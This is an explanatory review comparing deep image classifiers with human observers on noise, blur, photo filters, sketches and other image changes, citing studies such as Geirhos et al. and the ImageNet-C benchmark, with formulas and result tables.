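# Image classifiers and human vision on style changes, corruptions, adversarial examples and unseen classes

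## What does it mean for a person or a classifier to be robust to a changed image?

An image classifier is a trained network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog or truck. People do much the same when they name the object in a photograph, and both are nearly always right on ordinary photographs of everyday objects. Differences appear when the image is altered. A classifier or a person is robust to an alteration if it reduces their accuracy only slightly. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) measured robustness by degrading photographs step by step and recording how fast the share of correct answers fell for people and for networks.

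Alterations come in quite different kinds. Take a classifier with sixteen classes on its list, among them cat, dog, bear and elephant, and give it five pictures:

1. A plain photograph of a cat, much like the photographs in its training set.
2. A pencil sketch of the same cat. This is a style change: the rendering differs, and the animal's identity stays plain to people. Photo filters, paintings and cartoons belong here too.
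3. The photograph with random speckle on every pixel. This is a corruption, a degradation that nobody aimed at any network. Blur, fog and heavy compression are other examples.
4. The photograph with an adversarial perturbation, a small change that somebody computed to make one particular network answer wrongly. A person may notice no difference from the plain photograph.
5. A photograph of a giraffe. The list has no giraffe on it, so this is an unseen class.

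The sketch, the speckled photograph and the perturbed photograph all still show a cat, and "cat" is one of the available answers, so robustness to these changes means giving the same answer as before. Every available answer is wrong for the giraffe, so the right behaviour is to decline to answer, but a standard classifier's output doesn't include that option.

Of the four kinds of change, only adversarial perturbations are defined in terms of a network. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) define them for a network f and an image i that f classifies correctly. A perturbation δ is adversarial if f puts i + δ in a different class and the size of δ is below a fixed limit ε. In their example, changing each pixel in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its full range makes a standard network classify the photograph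 as "African crocodile".

The line between style changes and corruptions is less clear. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues tested greyscale pictures alongside noise and blur, but greyscale could also count as a style change, like one made with a photo filter.

Statisticians sort the same cases into two categories. Covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of the images, but not the label of any given image. Semantic shift introduces labels that were absent in training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) counts adversarial examples and style changes as covariate shift and new classes as semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, which seems right, since a sketch of a giraffe can differ from the training images in both style and class. The two categories are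 rather coarse, though. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that risks and remedies differ even within one category, since one shift may call for cleaning up the image and another for retraining the classifier.

### From picture to answer

A deep network is a very large collection of simple units, arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. To set the weights, a training program feeds in a batch of labelled photographs, compares the network's outputs with the labels, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight a little in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. The standard training set for the networks in this literature is ImageNet, which in its usual form has about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

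For each image the last layer produces one score per class. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores z₁ to z_K for K classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest p, and that p is its confidence. For three classes with scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the top score from 2 to 4 increases its probability to about 0.94, because the exponential grows so fast. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, since only the differences matter. The probabilities across the listed classes always add up to 1, even for an image that fits every class badly.

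In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), a standard network classified an ordinary photograph of a cat as 71.1% tabby cat, 17.3% grey fox and 3.3% Siamese cat. At that 71.1% confidence, the raw score for tabby cat was only about 1.4 higher than the score for grey fox.

Training usually reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, added up over the training images. Once nearly all the training images are classified correctly, the loss can still fall if the correct labels get even higher probabilities, so training keeps raising them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) offers this as a partial explanation for why networks of that period were overconfident. If confidence were a true probability of being right, about 80 of every 100 answers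 given with confidence 0.8 would be correct. An old five-layer network came close to that standard on a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Those test images were the same kind as the training images. On other kinds of images, a classifier's confidence can be even less informative. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave pure random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

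Three designs of network recur in the comparisons with people:

- A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, with the same weights at every position, and stacks layers of them so that later units respond to larger areas. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, was of this type, and so are the ResNets that led the field from about 2015 to 2020.
- A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, in every layer, lets each patch take in information from all the others, however far apart they lie.
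- An image-text model such as OpenAI's CLIP learns from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar numerical codes. It classifies by finding the class name whose code lies nearest to the picture's, so its user can write a new class list without retraining it.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers are architectures, while CLIP is a way of training. These categories overlap because CLIP's image encoder can use either architecture.

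### Inside and outside the training distribution

The training distribution is the range of images, with their typical statistics, from which the training examples came. To test a classifier, researchers normally hold back some images from the same source and count how many it gets right. This gives a precise measure of accuracy on images from that source. A common 50-layer ResNet labels 76% of ImageNet's held-out images correctly with its top answer, and because the test has 50,000 images, random sampling shifts that figure by less than half a percentage point.

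Accuracy on held-out images is an average over one distribution, so images that are rare in that distribution barely affect it. If one held-out image in ten thousand were a sketch, a classifier that failed on every sketch would lose only a hundredth of a percentage point. Many different rules for telling cats from dogs can agree on nearly every photograph in the set and disagree on sketches, and neither training nor the held-out test favours the rule that people would use. A high score on held-out images therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on out-of-distribution images, which differ from the training images in some systematic way. Performance on those images may still be good, but researchers have to measure it separately.

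It also follows that whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. The speckled cat is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but it may not be for a web-trained model, which learns from hundreds of millions or billions of images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a large web collection for the corruptions in a standard robustness test and easily found images with similar noise, blur and compression damage. A web-trained model that classifies noisy images well may therefore have trained on similar ones, so its score is weaker evidence that it is robust to unfamiliar changes.

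With people the difficulty goes deeper. Nobody has a list of everything a person has ever looked at, and Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that "out-of-distribution" consequently has no clear meaning for human vision. Their substitute is human difficulty. They take the accuracies of people on unaltered images and on altered ones, convert each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), and compute

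$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{altered}} - \bar{l}_{\text{unaltered}}}{s_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

where the bars mark averages of the converted accuracies and s is their spread across people on the unaltered images. The more negative Δ is, the further the alteration pushes people from their normal performance. Across 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, human accuracy differed reliably from normal in all but 7. In 11 of the 65 it was not reliably better than guessing, and a contest between people and networks on such images would tell very little.

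This scale measures how hard an alteration is, not whether it is new to the people looking at it. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues also addressed novelty. They argued that their observers had surely seen some distortions before, but that many of the exact manipulations in the experiment exist only in a laboratory, and people still did well on them.

### The laboratory trial

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on the same short task, which much of the later work has copied. The observer sits in a dark room with a chin rest. A small square marks the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, then the image appears for 200, and a patch of random noise replaces it for another 200. The observer then has 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen category icons. Five of the categories are animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, airplane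 and boat), and six are household objects (chair, bottle, knife, clock, oven and keyboard). Random guessing gives an accuracy of 1 in 16, or 6.25%. Observers failed to click in about 2% of trials, and these counted as errors.

The networks under test pass signals in one direction only, from the image to the answer, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. To leave as little time as possible for that feedback, the experiments show each image briefly and follow it immediately with the noise patch, or mask. "Human accuracy" in these studies therefore means accuracy after a single glance.

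The sixteen categories also address another mismatch, since ImageNet's labels are often more specific than the words people use. Its 1,000 classes include over a hundred breeds of dog, but most people shown a German shepherd will say "dog". The experimenters assigned ImageNet classes to the everyday categories using WordNet, a database of English that records which things are kinds of other things. They then added up the softmax probabilities within each category and took the category with the largest sum as the network's choice. For the cat photograph above, tabby and Siamese together give "cat" at least 74.4%, and grey fox is not counted because it belongs to none of the sixteen categories.

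Li and colleagues average the subclass probabilities instead of summing them, because summing may favour a category with many subclasses, such as dog. They also show each image for 2.5 seconds and use a different set of sixteen categories, so their human scores are not interchangeable with the earlier ones.

The 2018 distortion experiments used photographs from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already trained on clean versions of the test images. If anything, this should have helped them.

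### The original contrast

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues note that raindrops or snowflakes in front of an object barely hinder people from recognising it, and that people can make out objects at a parade through a shower of confetti even if they have never been in one before. The networks they tested could learn to handle a given distortion but showed "a strong generalisation failure towards previously unseen distortions". Geirhos and colleagues make a related claim about texture, which is a surface pattern, such as fur, whose statistics are the same across a region. They write that a cat with an elephant's skin is "an elephant to CNNs, and still a cat to humans" (CNNs are convolutional neural networks).

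These claims come from two papers that share several authors, including the first, and "Geirhos et al. 2018" can mean either. The paper on distortions went online in August 2018 and appeared at NeurIPS that year. The paper on texture and shape went online in November 2018 but appeared at ICLR in 2019, so some reference lists, such as the one in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), date it 2019. The texture paper itself uses "Geirhos et al. (2018)" for the distortion paper. The citation usually means the distortion paper when it accompanies a claim about noise or blur, and the texture paper when the claim is about elephant skin.

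Both papers describe the networks of their time. The main comparisons with people used convolutional networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and members of the VGG and ResNet families) trained on ImageNet. By 2021, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues reported in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that the best models beat people on most of their distortion tests. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers on new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models. Wichmann and Geirhos warn that any answer to whether networks are adequate models of human vision can only be "a snapshot in time".

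## How do people and networks compare when images are noisy, blurred or low in contrast?

Dim light makes a photograph noisy, a badly focused lens blurs it, and haze lowers its contrast. In the 2010s, noise and blur in particular reduced the accuracy of deep networks much more than that of people. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) was the first large test on natural photographs. Dodge and Karam tested four convolutional networks on 10,000 ImageNet images degraded by blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression. Compression did little harm until it was severe, and reduced contrast also did fairly little. Even moderate blur sharply cut the accuracy of all four networks, and noise had a similar effect. For one photograph of a Persian cat, blur hardly changed the first layer's responses, but the differences grew from layer to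 layer until the last convolutional layer responded quite differently.

Dodge and Karam judged that people could still easily recognise objects at a noise level where the networks averaged under 20% accuracy. They tested this the following year in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), recruiting 15 people online to tell ten dog breeds apart. Participants first studied 25 example photographs of each breed and could look back at them during the test. People and networks received each test image at its strongest distortion first, then in weaker versions until they named the breed correctly. People and networks did about equally well on clean images, but people did far better on noisy and blurred ones, even compared with networks trained on the same distortion. People had more trouble with blur than with noise, whereas the networks had more trouble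 with noise.

All these scores, and most of those that follow, describe networks of the 2010s and are now history.

### Twelve ways to degrade a photograph

The 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues tested more kinds of distortion under tighter control, using the sixteen-category laboratory task. It had twelve experiments and 82,880 human trials. The networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

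| Manipulation | What it does to the photograph | Levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Removes colour | 2 | About equal |
| Opponent colours | Swaps each colour for its opposite, at the same brightness | 2 | About equal |
| Low contrast | Pulls every pixel towards mid-grey, down to 1% of full contrast | 8 | People slightly ahead |
| Power equalisation | Gives every image the same balance of coarse and fine patterns | 2 | People slightly ahead |
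| Phase noise | Randomly shifts the wave patterns that add up to the image | 7 | People slightly ahead |
| Uniform noise | Adds a random amount to every pixel | 8 | People well ahead |
| Low-pass filtering | Blurs, removing fine detail | 8 | People well ahead |
| High-pass filtering | Removes broad light and dark areas, keeping fine detail | 8 | People well ahead |
| Rotation | Turns the image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 4 | People well ahead |
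| Eidolons I, II and III | Displace small parts of the image, with three settings for how well local structure survives | 8 each | People well ahead |

Only three to six people took part in each experiment, but each did over a thousand trials, typically 160 at each level of distortion. For a person who is right 75% of the time, the standard error over 160 trials is about 3.4 percentage points. The large differences in the table are far bigger than this, but the small ones could be due to chance.

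Exact figures for some of the manipulations appear in an earlier version of the study, which used AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. For the noise experiment, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, converted the photographs to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30%. With pixel values running from 0 for black to 1 for white, they then added to each pixel a random number between −w and w. Going from no noise to w = 0.1 changed the accuracies as follows:

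| Observer | No noise | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 was nine percentage points more accurate than people without noise and thirty-one points less accurate with it. In the same data, people fell to roughly 46% correct at a noise width of w = 0.35, while the networks fell to that accuracy at widths between 0.06 and 0.10. People therefore tolerated three and a half to six times as much noise.

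Colour and contrast caused much less trouble. Removing colour lowered accuracy by an average of 4.8 points for the three networks and 1.9 for people. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet dropped faster than people, but VGG-16 declined at about the same rate as people, and at 1% contrast it still got 17.5% right when people were at chance.

Eidolons are the clearest case of a distortion that people have had no chance to practise on, because they come from a software toolbox for vision research. At an intermediate strength, people named 75.3% of the objects correctly, while the networks averaged 38.3%. Past exposure to the exact distortion therefore can't fully explain the human lead.

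Networks also differed from people in which kind of noise was harder for them. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, compared 20 people with eight networks on two kinds. In white noise, each pixel varies independently, like static on an old television. In cloudy noise, neighbouring pixels get similar values, which creates patches. The study mixed images with noise and found the share of signal, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean), at which each observer reached 50% accuracy. People needed 0.255 in white noise and 0.315 in cloudy noise, so cloudy noise was harder for them. The networks needed more signal than people in both kinds, but white noise was harder for them, at 0.535 compared with 0.446 in cloudy noise.

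That order is odd, because white noise is easy to suppress. Averaging a block of sixteen neighbouring pixels cuts the spread of the noise to a quarter while keeping the larger shapes. A convolutional network's filters could do this averaging, but training on clean photographs does not encourage the network to learn it.

### Response entropy and the "bottle" answers

When people could no longer make out an object, they guessed, and their guesses covered all sixteen categories fairly evenly. The networks increasingly gave the same few answers. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the Shannon entropy of the answers. If p_i is the fraction of trials on which an observer gives answer i, then

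$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An observer who uses all sixteen answers equally often has p_i = 1/16 for each, so H is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, the maximum. An observer who always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. The test contains equally many images of each category, so a perfect observer would score 4 bits, but so would one who guessed evenly at random. Entropy has to be read alongside accuracy because it measures only bias towards particular answers.

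People continued to spread their answers almost evenly over the sixteen categories, with an entropy near the maximum of 4 bits. ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image under strong uniform noise, and favoured "dog" and "bird" under phase noise. The 2017 figures are similar. At noise level w = 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" 92% of the time, so the entropy of its answers was at most about 0.7 bits. GoogLeNet answered "bottle" 86% of the time, and VGG-16 answered "dog" 62.5% of the time.

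The categories the networks chose most often did not match the category frequencies in ImageNet and changed from one distortion to another. So the networks weren't falling back on the most common category, as a sensible observer with no information might. Their confidence mostly fell as the images got worse, but it rose again in all three networks at some of the highest levels of uniform noise and eidolon distortion. The noise itself therefore seems to have raised the score for "bottle". Geirhos and colleagues speculated in 2017, without testing the idea, that networks may treat noise as part of the object and its texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object.

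Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the bias was the main problem and was hiding useful information about the object. They flattened the softmax probabilities of a ResNet-50 at w = 0.1 and drew its answers at random from them, instead of always taking the top class. Spreading out the answers this way did not recover the object's identity. When the entropy of the network's answers matched that of people's answers, its accuracy had dropped below 10%, compared with 75% for people.

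### Training on one distortion and testing on another

The obvious remedy is to put degraded images into the training set. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, tried it with VGG-16 on noise and blur. They scored each network by the area under its curve of accuracy against distortion strength, where 1 would mean perfect accuracy at every strength. These are the results on Caltech101, a set of photographs of common objects:

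| Distortion added in training | Score on noise | Score on blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Noise | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Blur | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Each kind of training helped a great deal with its own distortion and little or not at all with the other. One possible reason is that noise and blur are opposites, since noise adds fine detail to an image and blur takes it away. Geirhos and colleagues included a pair of distortions that look alike, and trained their networks from scratch in three stages.

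In the first stage they trained nine copies of ResNet-50, each on a single kind of image, such as ordinary colour photographs, blurred images or images with uniform noise. Each network beat people by a large margin on the kind of image it was trained on, wherever human scores were available. This rules out the explanation that people lead because a standard network cannot recognise objects in heavy noise or blur. On distortions they had not been trained on, the specialised networks did slightly better than an ordinary one in a few cases and worse in others.

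The striking case was uniform noise against salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. To a person both look like speckle. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and one trained on uniform noise was close to chance on salt-and-pepper. (For salt-and-pepper noise there were no formal human data, only informal comparisons suggesting that people find the two about equally hard.)

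In the second stage, each network trained on an even mix of uniform noise and one other kind of image. Scores rose, including on a few distortions not in the mix. But these networks also trained for twice as long, and a network that trained for twice as long on uniform noise alone improved too, so the extra time may explain most of the gain.

In the last and broadest stage of training, two networks were each trained on eight kinds of image at once, with either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise left out. Both became highly accurate on all eight kinds, but got only 11 to 14% right on the noise they had not been trained on. Chance is 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing noise exceeded 70%. Each network's training had included the other speckle-like noise, yet it helped very little with the one left out.

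In these experiments, networks could learn to handle a distortion without learning to generalise to others. A rule that exploits the exact statistics of salt-and-pepper noise can label the training images as well as a more general rule. Training on more distortions doesn't obviously solve the problem, because the number of possible distortions has no limit. Human vision is evidence that a more general solution exists, since it handled all twelve manipulations reasonably well. Training on distorted images did stop the networks from overusing the answer "bottle". They spread their answers almost evenly across the categories, even when most of the answers were wrong.

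### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

By 2018 each laboratory was using its own distortions at its own strengths, which made results hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, supplied a common test called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
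- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five strengths, so the full set has 75 versions of every image, or 3.75 million images in total. Researchers are asked not to train networks on these corruptions, because the set is meant to measure how well a network handles damage that is new to it.

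A plain average of the error rates would give most weight to the corruptions that are hardest for every network. To correct for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet. Let E be the share of images that a network f gets wrong for corruption c at strength s. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is then

$$\mathrm{mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

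Researchers usually give it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, for example, misclassifies 70.7% of images under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five strengths. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's figure as 88.6%. ResNet-50's corruption error for Gaussian noise is therefore 70.7 / 88.6, or 80%. Under changed brightness, the two networks get 32.0% and 56.5% of images wrong, which gives a corruption error of 57%. Repeating the division for the other thirteen corruptions and averaging all fifteen results gives ResNet-50's published mCE of 76.7. VGG-19, an older network, scored 88.9.

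ResNet-50 is also better than AlexNet on clean images, with an error of 23.9% against 43.5%. To separate this advantage from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative version of the measure that first subtracts each network's clean error. For Gaussian noise it is (70.7 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5), or 104%, so noise raised ResNet-50's error by slightly more percentage points than AlexNet's. Over all fifteen corruptions the relative figure was 105%. They concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks, and that "our 'superhuman' classifiers are decidedly subhuman".

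The first of these conclusions depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. Noise cut AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5% to 11.4%, so it kept about a fifth of its original accuracy. ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 29.3% and kept nearly two fifths. Measured by the share of accuracy kept, the newer network was clearly more robust, though it still did badly. The second conclusion relies on studies like the ones above, because ImageNet-C did not include human scores.

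Larger networks and different training images soon lowered the mCE. ResNeXt-101, a bigger relative of ResNet-50, scored 62.2. A ResNet-50 trained partly on Stylized-ImageNet, whose photographs have the textures of random paintings, scored 69.3. Later models have left so little room for improvement on ImageNet-C that Li and colleagues built LAION-C as a harder successor.

### Later results on noise training

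In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) used ImageNet-C to show that training on one distortion can help with others, contrary to the claim that it doesn't. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. Its accuracy on clean photographs barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%, while its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%.

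As expected, much of that gain came from the noise corruptions. But accuracy on impulse noise, ImageNet-C's coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 24% to 57% even though the network had not trained on it. This kind of transfer had failed in 2018. On the twelve corruptions that aren't noise, average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on frosted-glass blur and pixelation rose by about ten points each, while accuracy on fog fell slightly.

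Rusak and colleagues point to the strength of the noise as the reason the two studies disagreed. It was much higher in the 2018 experiments, and they found that a badly chosen strength loses much of the benefit. The strongest uniform noise in 2018 had a standard deviation of about 0.52, close to the 0.5 that worked best for Rusak and colleagues, but it was added to images at 30% contrast, so it was more than three times as strong relative to the image.

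The strength of the noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Jang and colleagues trained VGG-19 on images that were as much as four-fifths noise and still found good transfer from white noise to salt-and-pepper noise, which they produced by the 2018 recipe. Like Rusak and colleagues, they started with a network that had already learned to recognise clean objects. The 2018 networks were trained from scratch, so they had to learn objects and distortions together. Rusak and colleagues also tried training from scratch, and it worked less well.

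The noise-trained VGG-19 beat all 20 people on both white and cloudy noise. Like people, it now did better with white noise. It also better predicted which images people found difficult. Across individual images, the noise level at which it recognised an object correlated at 0.53 with the level at which people did, compared with 0.24 for a VGG-19 trained only on clean images and 0.94 between two groups of people. On 102 web photographs of vehicles in bad weather, a version trained with noise on all 1,000 ImageNet classes also outperformed the standard network. However, training on only one kind of noise did not improve performance on the other.

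The 2018 finding therefore seems too strong as a general statement. Training on one distortion can help with another, but the benefit depends on how similar they are. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this similarity as a distance between image changes in a space of visual features. Networks did better when the training distortions were closer to those in the test. When Mintun replaced the ImageNet-C corruptions with others chosen to look different, several recent training methods lost a significant part of their robustness. A low mCE may therefore partly reflect training distortions that happen to resemble those in the test.

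## How do people and networks cope with photo filters, drawings and paintings?

Noise and blur hide part of an image, but a style change usually leaves the object clearly visible. Style changes range from photo filters, which alter only colour and tone, to line drawings, which keep little more than contours. If people are especially good at recognising things whose appearance has changed, their advantage over networks should be clear on these images.

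### Photo filters

In *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied 20 Instagram filters to every image in ImageNet and tested a ResNet-50 trained only on the unfiltered photographs. Its accuracy fell from 76.1% to an average of 67.2%. The "Toaster" filter lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points and "Gotham" by 21. Even "1977", which changes the colours only slightly, lowered it by about 5.

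The Gotham filter removes colour, but that probably explains little of the drop in accuracy, because greyscale alone harms networks only slightly. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) tested a ResNet-50 on small photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified about 92% of the originals, 87.7% of the greyscale versions and 62.8% of the versions with inverted colours, as in a photographic negative.

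The most harmful filters also changed the responses of the network's last convolutional layers the most. Wu and colleagues tried to undo this change by adding a small module that rescales and shifts the early layers' responses to suit each image. The module raised accuracy to 71.4% without changing the original network, recovering about half of the loss. So a good part of the problem seems to be a fairly simple shift in the network's responses, with the information about the object still there.

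Training the whole network further on filtered photographs worked even better, with 74.5% accuracy. But when this training covered only half of the classes, accuracy on filtered photographs of the other half fell from 67.6% to 60.0%, perhaps because the network had partly forgotten those classes. Training the module on the same half instead raised accuracy on the other half to 71.4%.

People probably recognise filtered photographs better than networks do, since Instagram users evidently recognise what is in each other's pictures. Wu and colleagues did not test people, so they could not measure how large the difference is.

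### Paintings, cartoons and sketches

In *Can Deep Neural Networks Rival Human Ability to Generalize*, Kubilius, Kar and colleagues (2018) tested people on both style changes and other distortions. Their pictures showed ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and apples, in six styles: computer-generated scenes, photographs, paintings, sketches, cartoons and line drawings. They also altered the scenes and photographs by shuffling blocks of the image, blurring it, swirling it or reducing the object to a silhouette. People recruited online saw each picture for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two names for the object. Each picture got about ten responses.

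The main network was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. The researchers replaced its last layer with a simple classifier for the ten categories and kept the other layers fixed. They trained one version of this classifier only on unaltered scenes and photographs, and another on the same number of pictures drawn from all the image sets.

The first version of the network matched people on most of the distortions. People did better on blurred images, outlines and objects redrawn as mosaics when the originals were computer-generated scenes, but the network did as well as people or better when the originals were photographs. Kubilius and colleagues suspect that the network made more use of the background, which in photographs gives clues to the object.

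People classified sketches, cartoons and line drawings more accurately than the network did, but not paintings, which may share many of the statistics of photographs. When the researchers gave the new classifier examples from every style, using at most 33 pictures per category, the network equalled or slightly exceeded human accuracy in all of the styles. Its earlier layers had trained only on ImageNet, but their responses already contained enough information to tell a cartoon dog from a cartoon bird, which the final layer had not been using correctly.

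The two-choice format makes differences look smaller, however. Suppose an observer recognises a fraction k of the pictures and guesses on the rest. The expected accuracy with n choices is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

If people recognise 90% of the pictures, a network recognises 50%, and both guess the rest, they will score 95% and 75% with two choices, but 91% and 53% with sixteen. A small difference in scores in this experiment could therefore reflect a fairly large difference in recognition.

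### Silhouettes and edge drawings

With sixteen choices and unmodified networks, the human lead was indeed much larger. In their paper on texture and shape, Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, all of which their four networks had classified correctly. They filled in each object's outline with black to make silhouettes, and used an edge-detection program to make something like line drawings. Ten people saw each set, after a look at one example of the manipulation. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, later tested sixteen standard convolutional networks on the same images and listed every individual score:

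| Observers | Edge drawings | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| People, average | 87% | 75% |
| People, lowest to highest | 61–96% | 64–85% |
| Networks, average | 23% | 45% |
| Networks, lowest to highest | 14–38% | 24–56% |

(The averages here come from the individual scores. The paper's text gives 54% as the network average for silhouettes, which doesn't agree with its own list.)

The least accurate person beat the most accurate network on both silhouettes and edge drawings. People were also more accurate on the edge drawings than on the silhouettes, while the networks were less accurate. Unlike silhouettes, edge drawings show contours inside the outline, such as the features of a face, and people could evidently use them. Any benefit these contours gave the networks was smaller than the harm done by reducing the image to thin lines, which look very little like a photograph.

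Higher accuracy on photographs did not reliably help with edge drawings either. ResNet-50 got 14% of them right, while the older and generally weaker AlexNet got 29%.

These results don't show what the networks were missing. Silhouettes and edge drawings have no texture, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that the overall statistics of these images also differ greatly from those of photographs, and networks tend to cope badly with any such change. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, whose statistics are closer to those of photographs.

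### ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R

Wang and colleagues released ImageNet-Sketch, one of two larger test sets that made it possible to track progress on drawings and other renditions. It has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet and about as many pictures as ImageNet's validation set, all of them sketch-like. AlexNet classified only about 12% of them correctly. Training methods that disrupt texture raised accuracy a little. According to *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), AlexNet reached 18.1% when its training photographs first passed through random filters, and 17.6% when it trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

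*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys, tattoos, origami and embroidery. Most came from Flickr searches for phrases like "lighthouse cartoon". Paid workers removed the wrong results, and graduate students then checked the remaining images. ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1% of ordinary photographs of the 200 classes but only 36.1% of the renditions.

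The people who collected ImageNet's pictures had instructions to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings". Training first on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images of the same kind, raised the score on renditions by only about one percentage point, to 37.2%. The most effective method in the study, which combined two ways of heavily distorting the training photographs, reached 46.8%.

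Scores rose much further with models trained on web data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists results for OpenAI's original CLIP and for a version trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

| Network | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
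|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 12.0% | – |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | – | 36.1% |
| CLIP, OpenAI | 63.4% | 42.3% | 69.2% |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | 62.9% | 49.4% | 73.5% |

Both CLIP models scored lower than ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs but about twice as high on ImageNet-R. They are small versions of CLIP, so their scores are better treated as a lower bound on what web-trained models can achieve than as the current record.

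Neither test set came with human scores. Geirhos and colleagues partly filled this gap in 2021 by testing people on pictures from ImageNet-Sketch in the sixteen-category laboratory task. They compared people with 52 models, including CLIP. People were still more robust on sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings, but the best models were more accurate than people on photographs repainted in the style of a random painting.

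Sketches range from careful drawings to a few strokes, and an average score hides this variation. *SEVA* (2023) addresses this with sketches at controlled levels of detail, made for comparing people with models.

### How much do web-trained models owe to the drawings they trained on?

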